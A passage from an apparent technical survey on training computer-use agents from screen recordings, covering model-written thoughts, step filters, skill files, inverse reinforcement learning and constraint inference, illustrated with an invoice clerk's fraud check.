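The agent then learns to produce the thought before the action. Write $h_t$ for everything recorded up to step $t$, including the current screen, and $c_t$ for the written thought. The behavior cloning objective becomes

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \left[ \log p_\theta(c_t \mid h_t) + \log p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, c_t) \right]$$

The action $a_t$ comes from the person and the thought $c_t$ comes from Claude, but the agent learns to imitate both.

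The generator is shown the action the person took, but the agent has to write its thought before acting. A thought like "the marker is on the supplier's name, so I should click there" would teach the agent nothing. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore prompt GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, not to justify a step by pointing to the recorded action or the red circle around its target, because "they are outcomes of hindsight". GPT-4.1 has to write in the first person, as if doing the task, and may choose a different action if it has a good enough reason.

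This probably makes the thoughts better for training, but it also means they come from GPT-4.1 rather than the expert. GPT-4.1 has to explain the click on the supplier's name with a reason that fits the invoice page, which doesn't mention fraud. It might still give suspected fraud as the reason, but it could just as easily write that the click was to review the supplier's details before paying.

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) used a simpler version to train an agent called PC Agent-E. For each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the task, the current screenshot, the recorded action, and the earlier actions with the thoughts it had written for them. A misreading at one step can therefore affect the thoughts for later steps. If Claude wrongly writes at step 2 that the clerk is looking up a due date, its later thoughts will probably be consistent with that.

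### What the thoughts add to training

The *OpenCUA* group trained an agent on 27,000 recordings with a basic recipe, and the agent completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, the benchmark that OSWorld-Verified later corrected. The full recipe reached 18.5% with about the same number of recordings, but it changed more than the thoughts. In a narrower test, the group kept the recordings fixed and replaced the long thoughts, which comment on earlier mistakes, with the shorter kind used in previous work, and success fell from 15.3% to 11.5%. The group suspects that the long thoughts help an agent notice and correct its own errors. These scores are for a small model, and newer agents do far better.

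At test time, the same agent completed 18.5% of tasks when it wrote a thought before each action and 16.9% when it wrote only the action. The difference is about six tasks, so training on the thoughts may account for much of the benefit. This comparison does not establish whether an agent acts on the reasons it writes.

Long thoughts can also do harm. The average thought in *GUI-Libra*'s data has 210 tokens, or word fragments. Training on these thoughts made a small model substantially worse at clicking the right spot on the screen, while training on the same actions without thoughts made it only slightly worse. To fix this, Yang and colleagues mixed examples with and without thoughts and gave the action more weight. Roughly, they multiply the second term in the objective above by a number larger than one. As that number grows, training approaches plain behavior cloning. Similarly, *OpenCUA*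 reports that an agent trained only on examples with thoughts scored 13.1%, while one trained on a mixture scored 18.5%.

Both groups adjusted the thoughts until the agent acted better. They checked the thoughts automatically against the screens and the recorded actions, but not with the people who made the recordings. Yang and colleagues would have had trouble asking those people, because their recordings came from seven public datasets. Asking AgentNet's annotators would have been fairly easy, since they already reviewed their own recordings before submitting them. The annotators might have accepted plausible thoughts without much reflection, but they could at least have rejected plainly wrong ones.

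### Safety checks that look like waste

If *OpenCUA*'s reflector, Claude, judges a step to be wrong or redundant, training ignores that step. This makes sense for AgentNet, because annotators were allowed to make mistakes and agents were meant to learn from the recovery. But the clerk's fraud check could look redundant in the recording, since she leaves the invoice, opens a page, changes nothing on it and comes back. If the reflector judges it redundant, the agent never learns to imitate it.

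*GUI-Libra* has a filter with a similar weakness. To remove bad annotations, a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, tries ten times to predict each recorded action, and the pipeline discards the step if fewer than three predictions match. This filter and a second one for misplaced clicks reduced roughly 170,000 steps to 81,000. A small model shown an unpaid invoice and told to pay it would probably click "Approve payment" nearly every time, so the filter would discard the visit to the supplier's record. The agent needs to be told about that visit because it is hard to predict.

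He and colleagues started with only 312 recordings, which two people made in a day. At each step, they kept the person's decision and had Claude suggest nine others without showing it what the person had done. They added all nine to the training data without trying them out, reasoning that most tasks can be done in several ways. That is true of typing and scrolling. But if all nine suggestions for the clerk's invoice page are to approve the payment, the policy that best fits these ten examples opens the supplier's record, as the clerk did, one time in ten.

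InvisibleMentor, a research system that flags inefficient steps in screen recordings, could make the same mistake about the clerk, but its suggestions go to the person who did the work. If it suggested that she stop opening the supplier's record, she could reply that she was checking the account number. She can't correct a training pipeline this way, because she isn't told when it drops a step.

A company could reduce this risk by counting how often each discarded step recurs. A slip of the mouse is unlikely to happen at the same point in 50 recordings. A "redundant" step that recurs that often is either a habit or a check, and it is worth asking the clerk which.

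### Writing instructions instead of thoughts

Other systems turn the recording into instructions, as the commercial recorders do, without changing the agent's weights. In Zhang, Guo and colleagues' *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026), a model uses marked screenshots to write four notes for each step: what is on the screen, what the user is thinking, what the user does, and what should happen next. In the paper's example, someone clicks the search bar, and the note on thinking is accurate but adds almost nothing to the record of the click: "The user intends to perform a search using the taskbar search functionality."

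The demonstrations were still useful. Given one demonstration of a similar task, the agent completed 217 of 361 tasks. On a sample of 30, it completed 19 with the demonstration and 11 without it. One task was to edit a file, copy it into a project folder and then record the change in GitHub Desktop. An agent without the demonstration did not copy the file, found no changes to record, and got stuck. Skipping that step causes visible trouble within a minute, but if an agent skips the clerk's check, no problem is visible until a supplier complains about not being paid.

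In *OmegaUse-SOP*, Xiao, An and colleagues (2026) divide the work between a model and a person. They worked with an engineering company that uses PVsyst, a program for designing solar power systems. After someone records a procedure, a model writes an instruction for each step. For example, it may describe Ctrl+S as saving the project after configuration. The paper calls this part the Reason module, but it mostly identifies what the person clicked on.

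A person then adds rules, because professional work "often depends on information that cannot be fully inferred from screenshots" and action logs. Both example rules came from an expert who had watched the agent make mistakes. One is about which arrow raises a number and which lowers it. With this approach, the clerk would add a rule about account numbers only after seeing the agent pay a fraudster, unless they thought of it beforehand.

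Three models completed one, two and three of five PVsyst tasks without the instructions, and each completed all five with them. Without the Reason module, one of these models completed two. Each result is the best of three attempts, so it measures the agents' capability more than their reliability.

After each step, the agent also compares the screen with the recorded one and can stop if they differ in a way that matters. This would not replace the clerk's check, because every supplier has a different account number, so a difference from the recording is normal.

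*UI-Mate* (2026), from a team at Tencent, gives the agent more freedom. It divides a recording into subtasks, each with a goal, a description of the actions, and a criterion for completion. The agent sees the goals of all the subtasks but only the detailed actions of the current one. It follows the live screen when the recording differs, and may skip steps it considers unnecessary. That flexibility would let it skip the clerk's reload once the bug was gone. The same flexibility might lead it to skip the fraud check, or to open the supplier's record and mark the subtask as finished once the page has loaded.

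*WORK2SKILL* (2026) comes closest to handling missing reasons explicitly. An agent with tools for opening files, viewing screenshots and sampling video writes a skill file, and can return to the recording when it has questions about its draft. It must keep any stopping conditions, dependencies between steps and recovery methods that the evidence supports. If the recording leaves something unclear, the file must either include an on-screen check for the agent that later uses it or state what is unknown.

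For the clerk's second step, a good entry might read: "The recording shows a visit to the supplier's bank details but not its purpose. Ask before leaving this out." But the rule only applies if the writing agent detects that the purpose is missing. If it treats the visit as ordinary navigation, it won't report any uncertainty. The automatic checks at the end wouldn't catch this mistake, because they cover the file's structure and the agent's use of its tools, not whether the skill is correct.

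### What the higher scores show

*WORK2SKILL* tested its skill files on 350 demonstrations. Of these, 64 came from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal and office tasks, and 286 came from OSWorld-Verified. Four models did each task with and without a skill file. They also did 64 altered versions of the MyPCBench tasks, using the original files. The table shows how many points the files added, on a scale of 0 to 100.

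| Model | MyPCBench | OSWorld-Verified | Altered MyPCBench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.54 | 7.50 | 8.30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 4.67 | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6.18 | 3.84 | 8.64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.84 | 5.93 | 8.45 |

These are solid gains, and they held up when the requirements changed. The files also seem to draw on the recordings, not only on what the writing model already knew. When GPT-5.5 wrote them without the selected screenshots, its score on MyPCBench fell by more than ten points.

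The form of the instructions mattered too. The group converted *ShowUI-Aloha*'s notes to plain text and gave them to the same four models. In six of the eight comparisons on the original tasks, the models scored lower with the notes than with no guidance. The conversion may have put the notes at a disadvantage, but describing every step of a recording is evidently not enough to help.

In one task, the user wanted a restaurant table for ten and had named three fallback restaurants. The skill file told the agent to recheck fields that might reset when it moved between pages, and the agent satisfied all eight requirements. With guidance from *ShowUI-Aloha* or another system instead, it scored 55 out of 100. So a model can write a useful check. But a field resetting is visible on the screen, and the score doesn't show whether the person in the recording was worried about it.

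The altered tasks differed in details such as a flight's destination and date. For the clerk, the equivalent would be a different supplier and amount. A wrong account number on an invoice is a different kind of change, because the agent has to stop.

Benchmarks have few tasks of that kind, and these studies removed some of them. *WORK2SKILL* left out OSWorld tasks that cannot be completed, since nobody can demonstrate them. He et al. dropped such tasks from their Windows benchmark because an agent could score well by declaring failure. Both decisions are reasonable, but the resulting scores are weak evidence of whether an agent refuses when it should.

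*UI-Mate* provides the clearest evidence that an agent can score better without an expert's reasons. One demonstration raised strict success on 33 long office tasks from 17.2% to 35.4%. The demonstrations were successful runs by a stronger agent on the same tasks, so the instructions could not have captured a human expert's reasons. *UI-Mate* already scores 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified without demonstrations, so the demonstrations presumably gave it a workable procedure for tasks whose instructions left out details.

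### Grouping steps under subgoals

The experiment by Xing and colleagues helps separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the notes attached to it, because every format contained the same recorded actions. On the vaguely worded Google Slides tasks, a flat list of steps raised the pass rate from 76.7% to 86.0%, and putting the steps under named subgoals such as "Select title element" raised it further to 90.7%.

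One version also gave each subgoal a precondition and a postcondition. For making a title bold, for example, the precondition was that the title text was selected, and the postcondition was that it was bold. This version also passed 90.7%, so adding the conditions made no measurable difference. Labelling the steps of a flat list by type didn't help either.

Grouping helped the agent see which actions belonged together. When asked to make a title and subtitle consistent, the agent succeeded in all three attempts without a demonstration, in none with the flat list, and in two with subgoals. The flat list had mixed up the steps for the title with those for the subtitle. But across all 85 tasks, subgoals beat the flat list on three and lost on one, which is too few to be sure that they are better. Only the comparison with no demonstration was statistically significant.

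Reasons may still matter. A fixed rule generated the subgoals from changes of page and type of action, so they contain no information about why a person acted. The preconditions described the state of the slide, but the agent wrote its whole plan before any of it ran, so it couldn't notice partway through that a precondition had failed. A precondition like "Approve only if the account numbers match" is useful in the rare case where the numbers differ and the agent can still stop.

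### The usual reason and the clerk's own

Suppose many clerks would produce exactly the same recording $T$, for different reasons. Let $P(r \mid T)$ be the share of them whose reason is $r$, and $q(r \mid T)$ the chance that the model writes $r$. The chance that the written reason is the real one is then

$$\sum_r q(r \mid T)\,P(r \mid T) \le \max_r P(r \mid T)$$

By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the model's explanation is an outsider's guess, and the model will be right most often if it always writes the most common reason. If 80% of these clerks open the supplier's record to compare account numbers and 20% do it out of habit, the model can be right at most 80% of the time, and it will be wrong about every clerk who acts out of habit. A more capable model may get closer to this limit by using more of the recording and more information about office work, but it can't exceed it.

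A model's guess at an expert's reason can be useful even when it is wrong. If the clerk opens the record out of habit and the model writes that she is comparing account numbers, an agent that learns to compare them will be safer than she is. GPT-4o's advice in Cho and colleagues' tutoring study was similarly useful to beginners, whether or not it matched what the tutors had been thinking. But an invented purpose can also mislead an agent into treating a habit as a requirement.

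Even a correct thought can leave out what the agent needs. Here is what a model might plausibly write for the clerk's five steps.

| Step | Thought a model might write | What the agent still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts by amount | "I'll sort the list so the largest invoices come first" | The order doesn't matter |
| Opens the supplier's record | "I should review the supplier's details before paying" | Which detail to compare, and what to do if it differs |
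| Reloads the invoice | "I'll refresh the page to see the latest status" | The bug behind this has been fixed |
| Approves the payment | "Everything looks correct, so I can approve" | What "everything" includes |
| Saves a PDF | "I'll keep a copy for the records" | Whether anyone needs the copy |

None of these thoughts is false, except perhaps the last. They would pass a check that compares them with the screen, and an agent trained on them would sound as if it understood the job. The second and fourth are the most worrying, because a manager who read them might believe the agent was checking for fraud.

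Benchmarks such as GUIDE measure how accurately models infer users' intentions. But the company couldn't learn much about this action from an average score over many ordinary ones, because a model could interpret nearly every search and menu click correctly and still misinterpret the few steps that guard against a rare loss.

It would help if the model attached a confidence level to each reason. The General User Models of Shaikh and colleagues (2025) do this for statements they infer about a person from what she does on her computer. For the clerk, such a system might assign 90% confidence to the statement that she opens the record to compare account numbers, and 40% to the statement that she saves the PDF for an auditor. If the confidence levels are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the statements rated at 90% will be true.

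Confidence levels could supply the $p$ in the earlier rule for deciding which questions to ask, since the chance of a misunderstanding is one minus the confidence. But the company should also consider how much harm a misunderstanding would do. It should ask the clerk about the fraud check first, even though only 10% doubt remains there and the model is just 40% confident in its guess about the PDF. A wrong guess about the PDF would do little harm as long as the agent keeps saving the file, while a mistake about the fraud check could do much more.

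## Inferring the expert's goals as a reward function

When a model writes reasons for the clerk's steps, it relies on what people in her position usually want. Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, instead uses her choices to estimate what she wants. The result is a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how much she values it. An agent with the right reward function could handle an invoice unlike any in the recordings by comparing the outcomes of different actions.

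In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the agent learns to maximize it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assume that the observed behavior is optimal and look for rewards that would make it so. A reward fits if, in every situation, the expert's action leads to at least as much total reward as any alternative. Many rewards meet this condition, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward under which the expert's behavior beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

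### The maximum entropy method

Real people make mistakes, so perfect behavior is a strict assumption. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that sequences of actions with a higher reward are more likely. The researcher first chooses features, which are things to count in a sequence, such as left turns on a drive. Write $f_\zeta$ for the feature counts of a sequence $\zeta$, and $\theta$ for the weights that say how much the person values each feature. The reward of the sequence is $\theta^\top f_\zeta$, and its probability is

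$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}$ over all possible sequences. One extra point of reward makes a sequence about 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from the principle behind the formula. Many probability distributions have the same average feature counts as the recordings, and this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences beyond those counts.

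The fitting procedure is a loop:

1. Count the features in each recording and take the average.
2. Start with a guess at the weights.
3. Work backward from the end of the task to find how likely each action is in each situation under these weights.
4. Work forward from the start to find how often each situation would come up, and so what feature counts the weights predict.
5. Raise the weight of any feature that is more common in the recordings than in the prediction, and lower the weight of any that is less common.
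6. Repeat from step 3 until the two sets of counts match.

At that point, the weights make the recordings as probable as possible, which is why statisticians call them maximum-likelihood weights.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their features included miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. On new trips, the method's most likely route matched an average of 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. The weights express the drivers' aversion to each kind of turn in seconds, but they don't show whether drivers avoid a turn because it is slow or because it is dangerous.

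### Fifty invoices

Suppose the clerk has only two possible sequences. She can open the supplier's record and then approve the payment, or approve it straight away. The only feature that differs is whether she opened the record. If its weight is $w$, the probability that she opens it is

$$P(\text{open}) = \frac{e^w}{e^w + 1}$$

If she opened the record in 48 of 50 recordings, the loop would stop when this probability reached 96%, at a weight of about 3.2. But if she opened it in all 50, the probability would have to reach 100%. No finite weight is large enough for that, so the loop would keep raising the weight forever.

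The usual remedy is to penalize large weights, for example by subtracting $cw$ from the logarithm of the recordings' probability, where $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight then stops at about 3.9 with $c = 1$ and about 6.2 with $c = 0.1$. The clerk behaved identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty.

The method weights the other steps in the same way. Sorting the list, which she did in 48 recordings in the earlier example, gets a weight of 3.2. The reload gets the same weight as the fraud check if she never skips either. The method treats opening the record as a goal in itself, so an agent that maximized this reward would open the record and then approve the payment whatever the numbers were.

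### How the features decide the answer

A small change to the feature can produce a very different answer. Suppose the feature is the number of times the clerk opens the record for each invoice, which could be zero, one or two. She always opens it exactly once. With a weight of zero, all three options are equally likely, so the predicted average is one visit. That already matches her average, so the loop stops there. The inferred reward gives no value to opening the record, and the model predicts that she will skip it on a third of invoices.

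A more sensible feature is "paid without seeing that the account numbers match". Suppose this subtracts $b$ points from her reward, while paying an invoice adds $u$ points. The table gives the total reward for three things she could do.

| Action | Numbers match | Numbers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without looking | $u - b$ | $u - b$ |
| Look, then approve | $u$ | $u - b$ |
| Look, then hold the payment | $0$ | $0$ |

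With this reward, the agent correctly holds the payment when the account numbers differ, provided $b$ is larger than $u$. But 50 recordings with matching numbers don't show which is larger. Fitting the reward to them with the same penalty as before ($c = 1$) raises both values to about 3.9, so paying and holding have exactly the same reward on an invoice with a changed account number. One recording of the clerk holding such a payment would make the reward for holding higher.

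Whoever included this feature had already guessed the reason for the check. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise assumes that the features are known in advance. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces hand-picked features with a neural network, which could in principle learn from screenshots that the two numbers have to match, but the network would still need recordings in which the numbers differ.

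Ziebart and colleagues' method also fits the fraud check poorly because, when actions have uncertain results, their approximation assumes that chance has little effect on what people do. That is reasonable for driving, but whether the clerk pays depends on what she finds in the supplier's record. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles chance better. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation.

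### Rewards that no recording can separate

Even unlimited recordings would leave some of the reward undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much for several kinds of data.

One ambiguity is that reward can move between steps without changing any decision. If the clerk received a dollar whenever she opened the supplier's record and lost it when she left, she would have no reason to act differently, as long as she cared equally about money now and a minute later. So a high reward for the record page doesn't prove that she values being there.

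Different rewards can also predict the same behavior because only the average reward of an uncertain action affects the decision to take it. Suppose the account numbers differ on 1 invoice in 200. A reward of 0 for opening the record, whatever it shows, then has the same average as a reward of +1 for a match and −199 for a mismatch. But if fraud became more common and 1 number in 20 differed, the second reward would average −9 per visit. An agent using it would have a reason to stop opening the record when checking mattered more. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the chances of different outcomes change in enough situations, a learned reward may imply almost anything about what to do.

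Recordings of an optimal expert also leave the reward almost unconstrained in situations she never reaches, such as an invoice with a wrong account number.

None of this matters much while conditions stay the same, because an agent then needs only a reward that leads to the right behavior. Skalse and colleagues show that most of the data sources they study provide enough information for that in a fixed environment. They also show that combining sources can help if each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves open. For example, the company could also ask the clerk whether it is worse to pay an invoice whose account number has changed or to leave a genuine invoice unpaid for a day. The company would learn from her answer whether $b$ is larger than $u$, but she would be judging a hypothetical case unless she had faced the choice before.

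### Separating goals from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the clerk is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, meaning whatever process turns the reward into actions. An explanation fits if its planner, given its reward, produces the observed behavior. All of these explanations would fit the clerk:

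| What she wants | How she chooses actions |
|---|---|
| To pay real suppliers and avoid fraud | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| To pay fraudsters and avoid real suppliers | By doing the opposite of what a sensible person with that goal would do |
| Nothing | By following a fixed routine |
| To make exactly these clicks | By taking whatever is most rewarding right now |

Different reward functions can predict the same action in every situation, including unrecorded ones, so neither more data nor watching the expert in other environments helps tell them apart.

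Preferring simple explanations probably won't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the clerk's behavior. Given a program that does so, the third and fourth rows take only a few more lines. The second row is the first with the signs of the reward and the planner both reversed, so the two are about equally long. The sensible explanation must also include which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, so it is probably longer than the third and fourth.

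They argue for that last step without proving it, and the result depends on using a reasonable programming language. But their main conclusion seems right. An observer needs some assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and can't get those assumptions from behavior alone.

In an office, a manager can easily dismiss extreme explanations, such as that the clerk wants to pay fraudsters, but smaller mistakes are harder to distinguish from goals. The maximum entropy method treats departures from the best action as random, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes make this kind of inference inaccurate. If the clerk still reloads the page every time even though the bug is gone, the method will infer that she values reloading.

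### The same person in different conditions

If the company assumes that the clerk acts sensibly, changing her working conditions can reveal a lot about her goals. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of someone who always takes the shortest path through a maze to square X. This person may also like square Y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the maze's walls can show whether they do. If the person goes to Y when it is 4 steps away and X is 11, then Y must be worth something to them, and we learn roughly how much compared with X.

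Amin and Singh prove that if an experimenter had complete control over what each action leads to, the number of experiments needed to estimate a subject's rewards would grow only with the logarithm of the number of situations. The proof requires that the subject always acts optimally. In a more realistic simulation, the experimenter could only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid, where the largest reward was 10. The best estimate from a single maze was still wrong by more than 5 on its worst square.

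Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, allow for some randomness in behavior. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the person takes action $a$ in situation $s$. They show that the rewards consistent with this behavior are exactly those of the form

$$r(s, a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how random her choices are, $\gamma$ is how much she cares about the future, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the action leads to situation $s'$, and $v(s)$ is the value she places on situation $s$. Since $v$ can be any function, observing her in one environment leaves one unknown number for each situation. If the same person, with the same reward, acts in two sufficiently different environments, her behavior determines the reward except for a constant added to every reward,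 which doesn't affect her decisions.

The formula has the earlier problem if the clerk never skips the record. The estimated probability of skipping it is then zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity.

Still, the idea is useful without the exact mathematics. Suppose a software update puts the supplier's stored account number on the clerk's invoice page. If she stops opening the supplier's record, she was probably opening it to see that number. If she keeps opening it, she may be doing so from habit or for some other information. The company could learn this from ordinary invoices, without waiting for a fraudulent one, but it would still have to find out what she does when the numbers differ.

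*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies similar reasoning to two experts who work in different environments but have the same reward. The result doesn't strictly apply if their rewards differ, as they would if two clerks at different branches both wanted to avoid fraud but only one also liked to pay large invoices first.

### Showing a task and doing it

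Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the expert is just doing the task. People who know that someone will learn from them behave differently. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, model this in stages. A person doing the task favors actions with a high long-term reward. An observer sees the resulting sequence $j$ and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible reward $R$ is. A person showing the task chooses a sequence that will lead this observer to the right reward:

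$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^\alpha}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j')^\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means that she tries harder to pick the most informative sequence.

For example, suppose the clerk can demonstrate on either an ordinary practice invoice or one with a changed account number. The observer initially thinks she is equally likely to be checking for fraud or acting out of habit. The ordinary invoice leaves the probability of a fraud check at 50%. If she uses the changed invoice and holds the payment, the observer might become 99% sure that she is checking for fraud. She would choose the changed invoice about two times in three with $\alpha = 1$, and about 97% of the time with $\alpha = 5$.

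Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments with 60 online participants each, a few of whom they excluded. In the first experiment, people moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the second group earned it if a partner who saw their route learned where the goal was. Any route that reached the goal would reveal its location, but people in the second group preferred routes that made it obvious early. On the two goals where the model predicted a difference, they took such a route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

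In the second experiment, each of three tile colors either was safe or carried a point penalty, and participants knew which were safe. The doing group took efficient routes to the exit, while the showing group took detours over safe colored tiles and sometimes went back and forth across them. The showing group revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the doing group. A standard algorithm with no model of teaching recovered the true rewards more accurately from the showing group's routes than from the doing group's.

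This suggests that users of Record & Replay or Record a skill may give an agent better evidence than Meta's employees did, since those employees were just working. A clerk recording a skill might click back and forth between the invoice and the supplier's record to make her comparison obvious, and the action trace would include those clicks, whereas it would miss a glance.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues prove in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when a person and a learner share a goal that only the person knows, the person's best behavior generally differs from how she would act alone and may include active teaching.

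But Ho and colleagues told their participants exactly what the observer didn't know, whereas the clerk may not realize that anyone could mistake her fraud check for a habit. The software also needs to know whether a recording is a teaching demonstration, because an agent trained on one by behavior cloning would learn to go back and forth between the two pages on every invoice.

### Using language to narrow the reward

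A few words from the expert can rule out many rewards at once. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combines words and demonstrations to teach a robot arm how to carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A demonstration of a curved path fits several rewards, because the user may want the arm to avoid the laptop, stay near the person, or simply move in curves.

The method uses GPT-4o to identify, from the user's instruction, which of 19 numbers describing the scene matter. For "Stay away from the laptop", these are the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand. Training penalizes the reward model if its output changes when the irrelevant numbers change.

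If the user says only "Stay away", GPT-5 also receives the demonstrated path and the shortest path between its endpoints. It then suggests instructions that would explain the difference. In tests with six preferences, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time.

In simulation, an earlier method that simply gave the instruction to the reward model needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as Hwang and colleagues' method. They also tested their method on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by moving the arm by hand. When they used the learned reward to choose among recorded paths, the loss compared with the best path was about 45% smaller than with the earlier method.

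The comparison with a shortest path would also work well for the clerk's screen. The shortest way to pay an invoice is to click "Approve payment", so the visit to the supplier's record is a detour that needs a reason. If the clerk had said "make sure it's right", a model could infer from the detour that "it" included something in the record.

The model's guess could also leave out something important. With clarified instructions instead of vague ones, the share of selected numbers that were important rose from 53% to 71%, but the share of important numbers that the model selected fell slightly, from 91% to 88%. For a safety check, leaving out important numbers is a more serious error than including unimportant ones.

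*Reward-Zero* (2026) lists broader problems with language-based rewards, including hidden biases in the language model and agents that exploit flaws in the reward. It notes that recent proposals emphasize having people refine the results.

### Has anyone tried this on desktop work?

A brief search found no published system that infers a person's reward function from recordings of ordinary desktop work. The closest research is on language models. *rePIRL* (2026) uses expert examples to learn a reward for each step of a model's reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) similarly learns a reward from experts' written reasoning. Both use examples in which the expert's reasoning is already written out.

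*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) is more relevant because it works from actions. Its method learns a reward that scores the expert's actions above the agent's, trains the agent on that reward, and then updates the reward to separate the expert from every earlier version of the agent. On the clerk's recordings, this reward would probably favor opening the supplier's record once an agent began to skip it. But on ordinary invoices, it would have no basis for penalizing an agent that opened the record and ignored the numbers.

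Computer-use agents mostly learn by methods other than inferring a reward from the expert's behavior. *PRO-CUA* (2026) describes the prevailing method as filtered behavior cloning, in which the agent imitates only selected recordings. When researchers use rewards, they usually design them or have a model judge the agent's work. In *UI-Mate*, a demonstration changes what the agent sees, but the reward comes from a program that inspects the computer's final state.

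*ToolCUA* (2026) adds rewards for using tools appropriately and for taking an efficient path. This makes sense for many tasks, but a reward for shorter paths would penalize the clerk's fraud check unless the outcome reward included the cost of paying a fraudster.

Inferring a reward function is also harder for desktop work. Ziebart and colleagues had a map with more than 300,000 road segments and knew where every turn led. Nobody has such a map of an accounting program, where each supplier and each typed character can produce a new screen. A learner would have to try alternative actions to estimate where they lead, so the company would need a test copy of the program in which the agent could pay the wrong account without costing the company money.

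## Inferring safety checks that nobody stated

Some of the clerk's rules are limits, which she won't break however much time it would save. When someone has entered the same invoice twice, the quickest fix is the "Delete" button, but she never presses it. She marks the second entry as void and types a note, because an auditor has to be able to see every entry. A reward function doesn't represent such limits well, because it puts everything she cares about on one scale, where enough saved time can make up for almost anything.

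Opening the supplier's record is a check, something she does to learn a fact before she acts. An agent can respect a limit by not taking an action, but to carry out a check it has to know what to look for and what to do about the result.

### Limits the expert never crosses

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on the maximum entropy method but treat the reward as known and look for what is off limits. In an office, the known reward could be as simple as finishing the task in few clicks. If $C$ is a set of constraints, the earlier formula for the probability of a sequence $\zeta$ becomes

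$$P(\zeta \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{Z(C)}$$

where $R(\zeta)$ is the reward and the sum $Z(C)$ now covers only the sequences that $C$ allows. Any other sequence has probability zero. Adding a constraint makes $Z(C)$ smaller, so whatever remains allowed becomes more likely. If $C$ rules out a share $p$ of what the model expected the clerk to do, then $N$ recordings that all respect $C$ become $(1/(1-p))^N$ times as likely.

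Suppose the model, using clicks alone, predicts a 60% chance that the expert will delete a duplicate invoice in each recording, but she never does so in ten recordings. The constraint "never delete" makes those recordings about 9,500 times as likely, so it explains them well. She never opens the help page either, but the predicted chance of that was only 1% per recording, so forbidding it makes the recordings just 1.1 times as likely.

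The method adds constraints in a loop:

1. Work out from the reward how often each situation, action and feature should turn up.
2. Among those that never appear in the recordings, find the one the model expected most often.
3. Forbid it and recalculate.
4. Stop when the next constraint would barely improve the match with the recordings.

The last step is essential because forbidding the help page improves the match slightly. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any combination of situations and actions can be forbidden, forbidding everything the expert didn't do always scores best.

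In one test of the method, 16 volunteers walked across a room around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the empty room. The method correctly inferred from the volunteers' routes that there was an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three free squares as blocked. In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, it missed a ban on one diagonal move because that move led away from the goal, so nobody would have made it even if it were allowed. The method can therefore find a limit only if people would otherwise have a reason to cross it. A missed limit does no harm until a new task makes crossing it worthwhile.

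Scobee and Sastry also require every demonstration to respect the constraint. If the clerk once deleted an entry she had just created by accident, the method could no longer learn "never delete", though it might learn a narrower rule if the features distinguished that deletion from others.

### Learning a limit from several tasks

Even with a stopping rule, an agent tends to infer too many constraints from recordings of a single task. For example, a clerk who is paying invoices has no reason to open the refunds page. An agent that concluded the page was forbidden could not issue a refund when asked.

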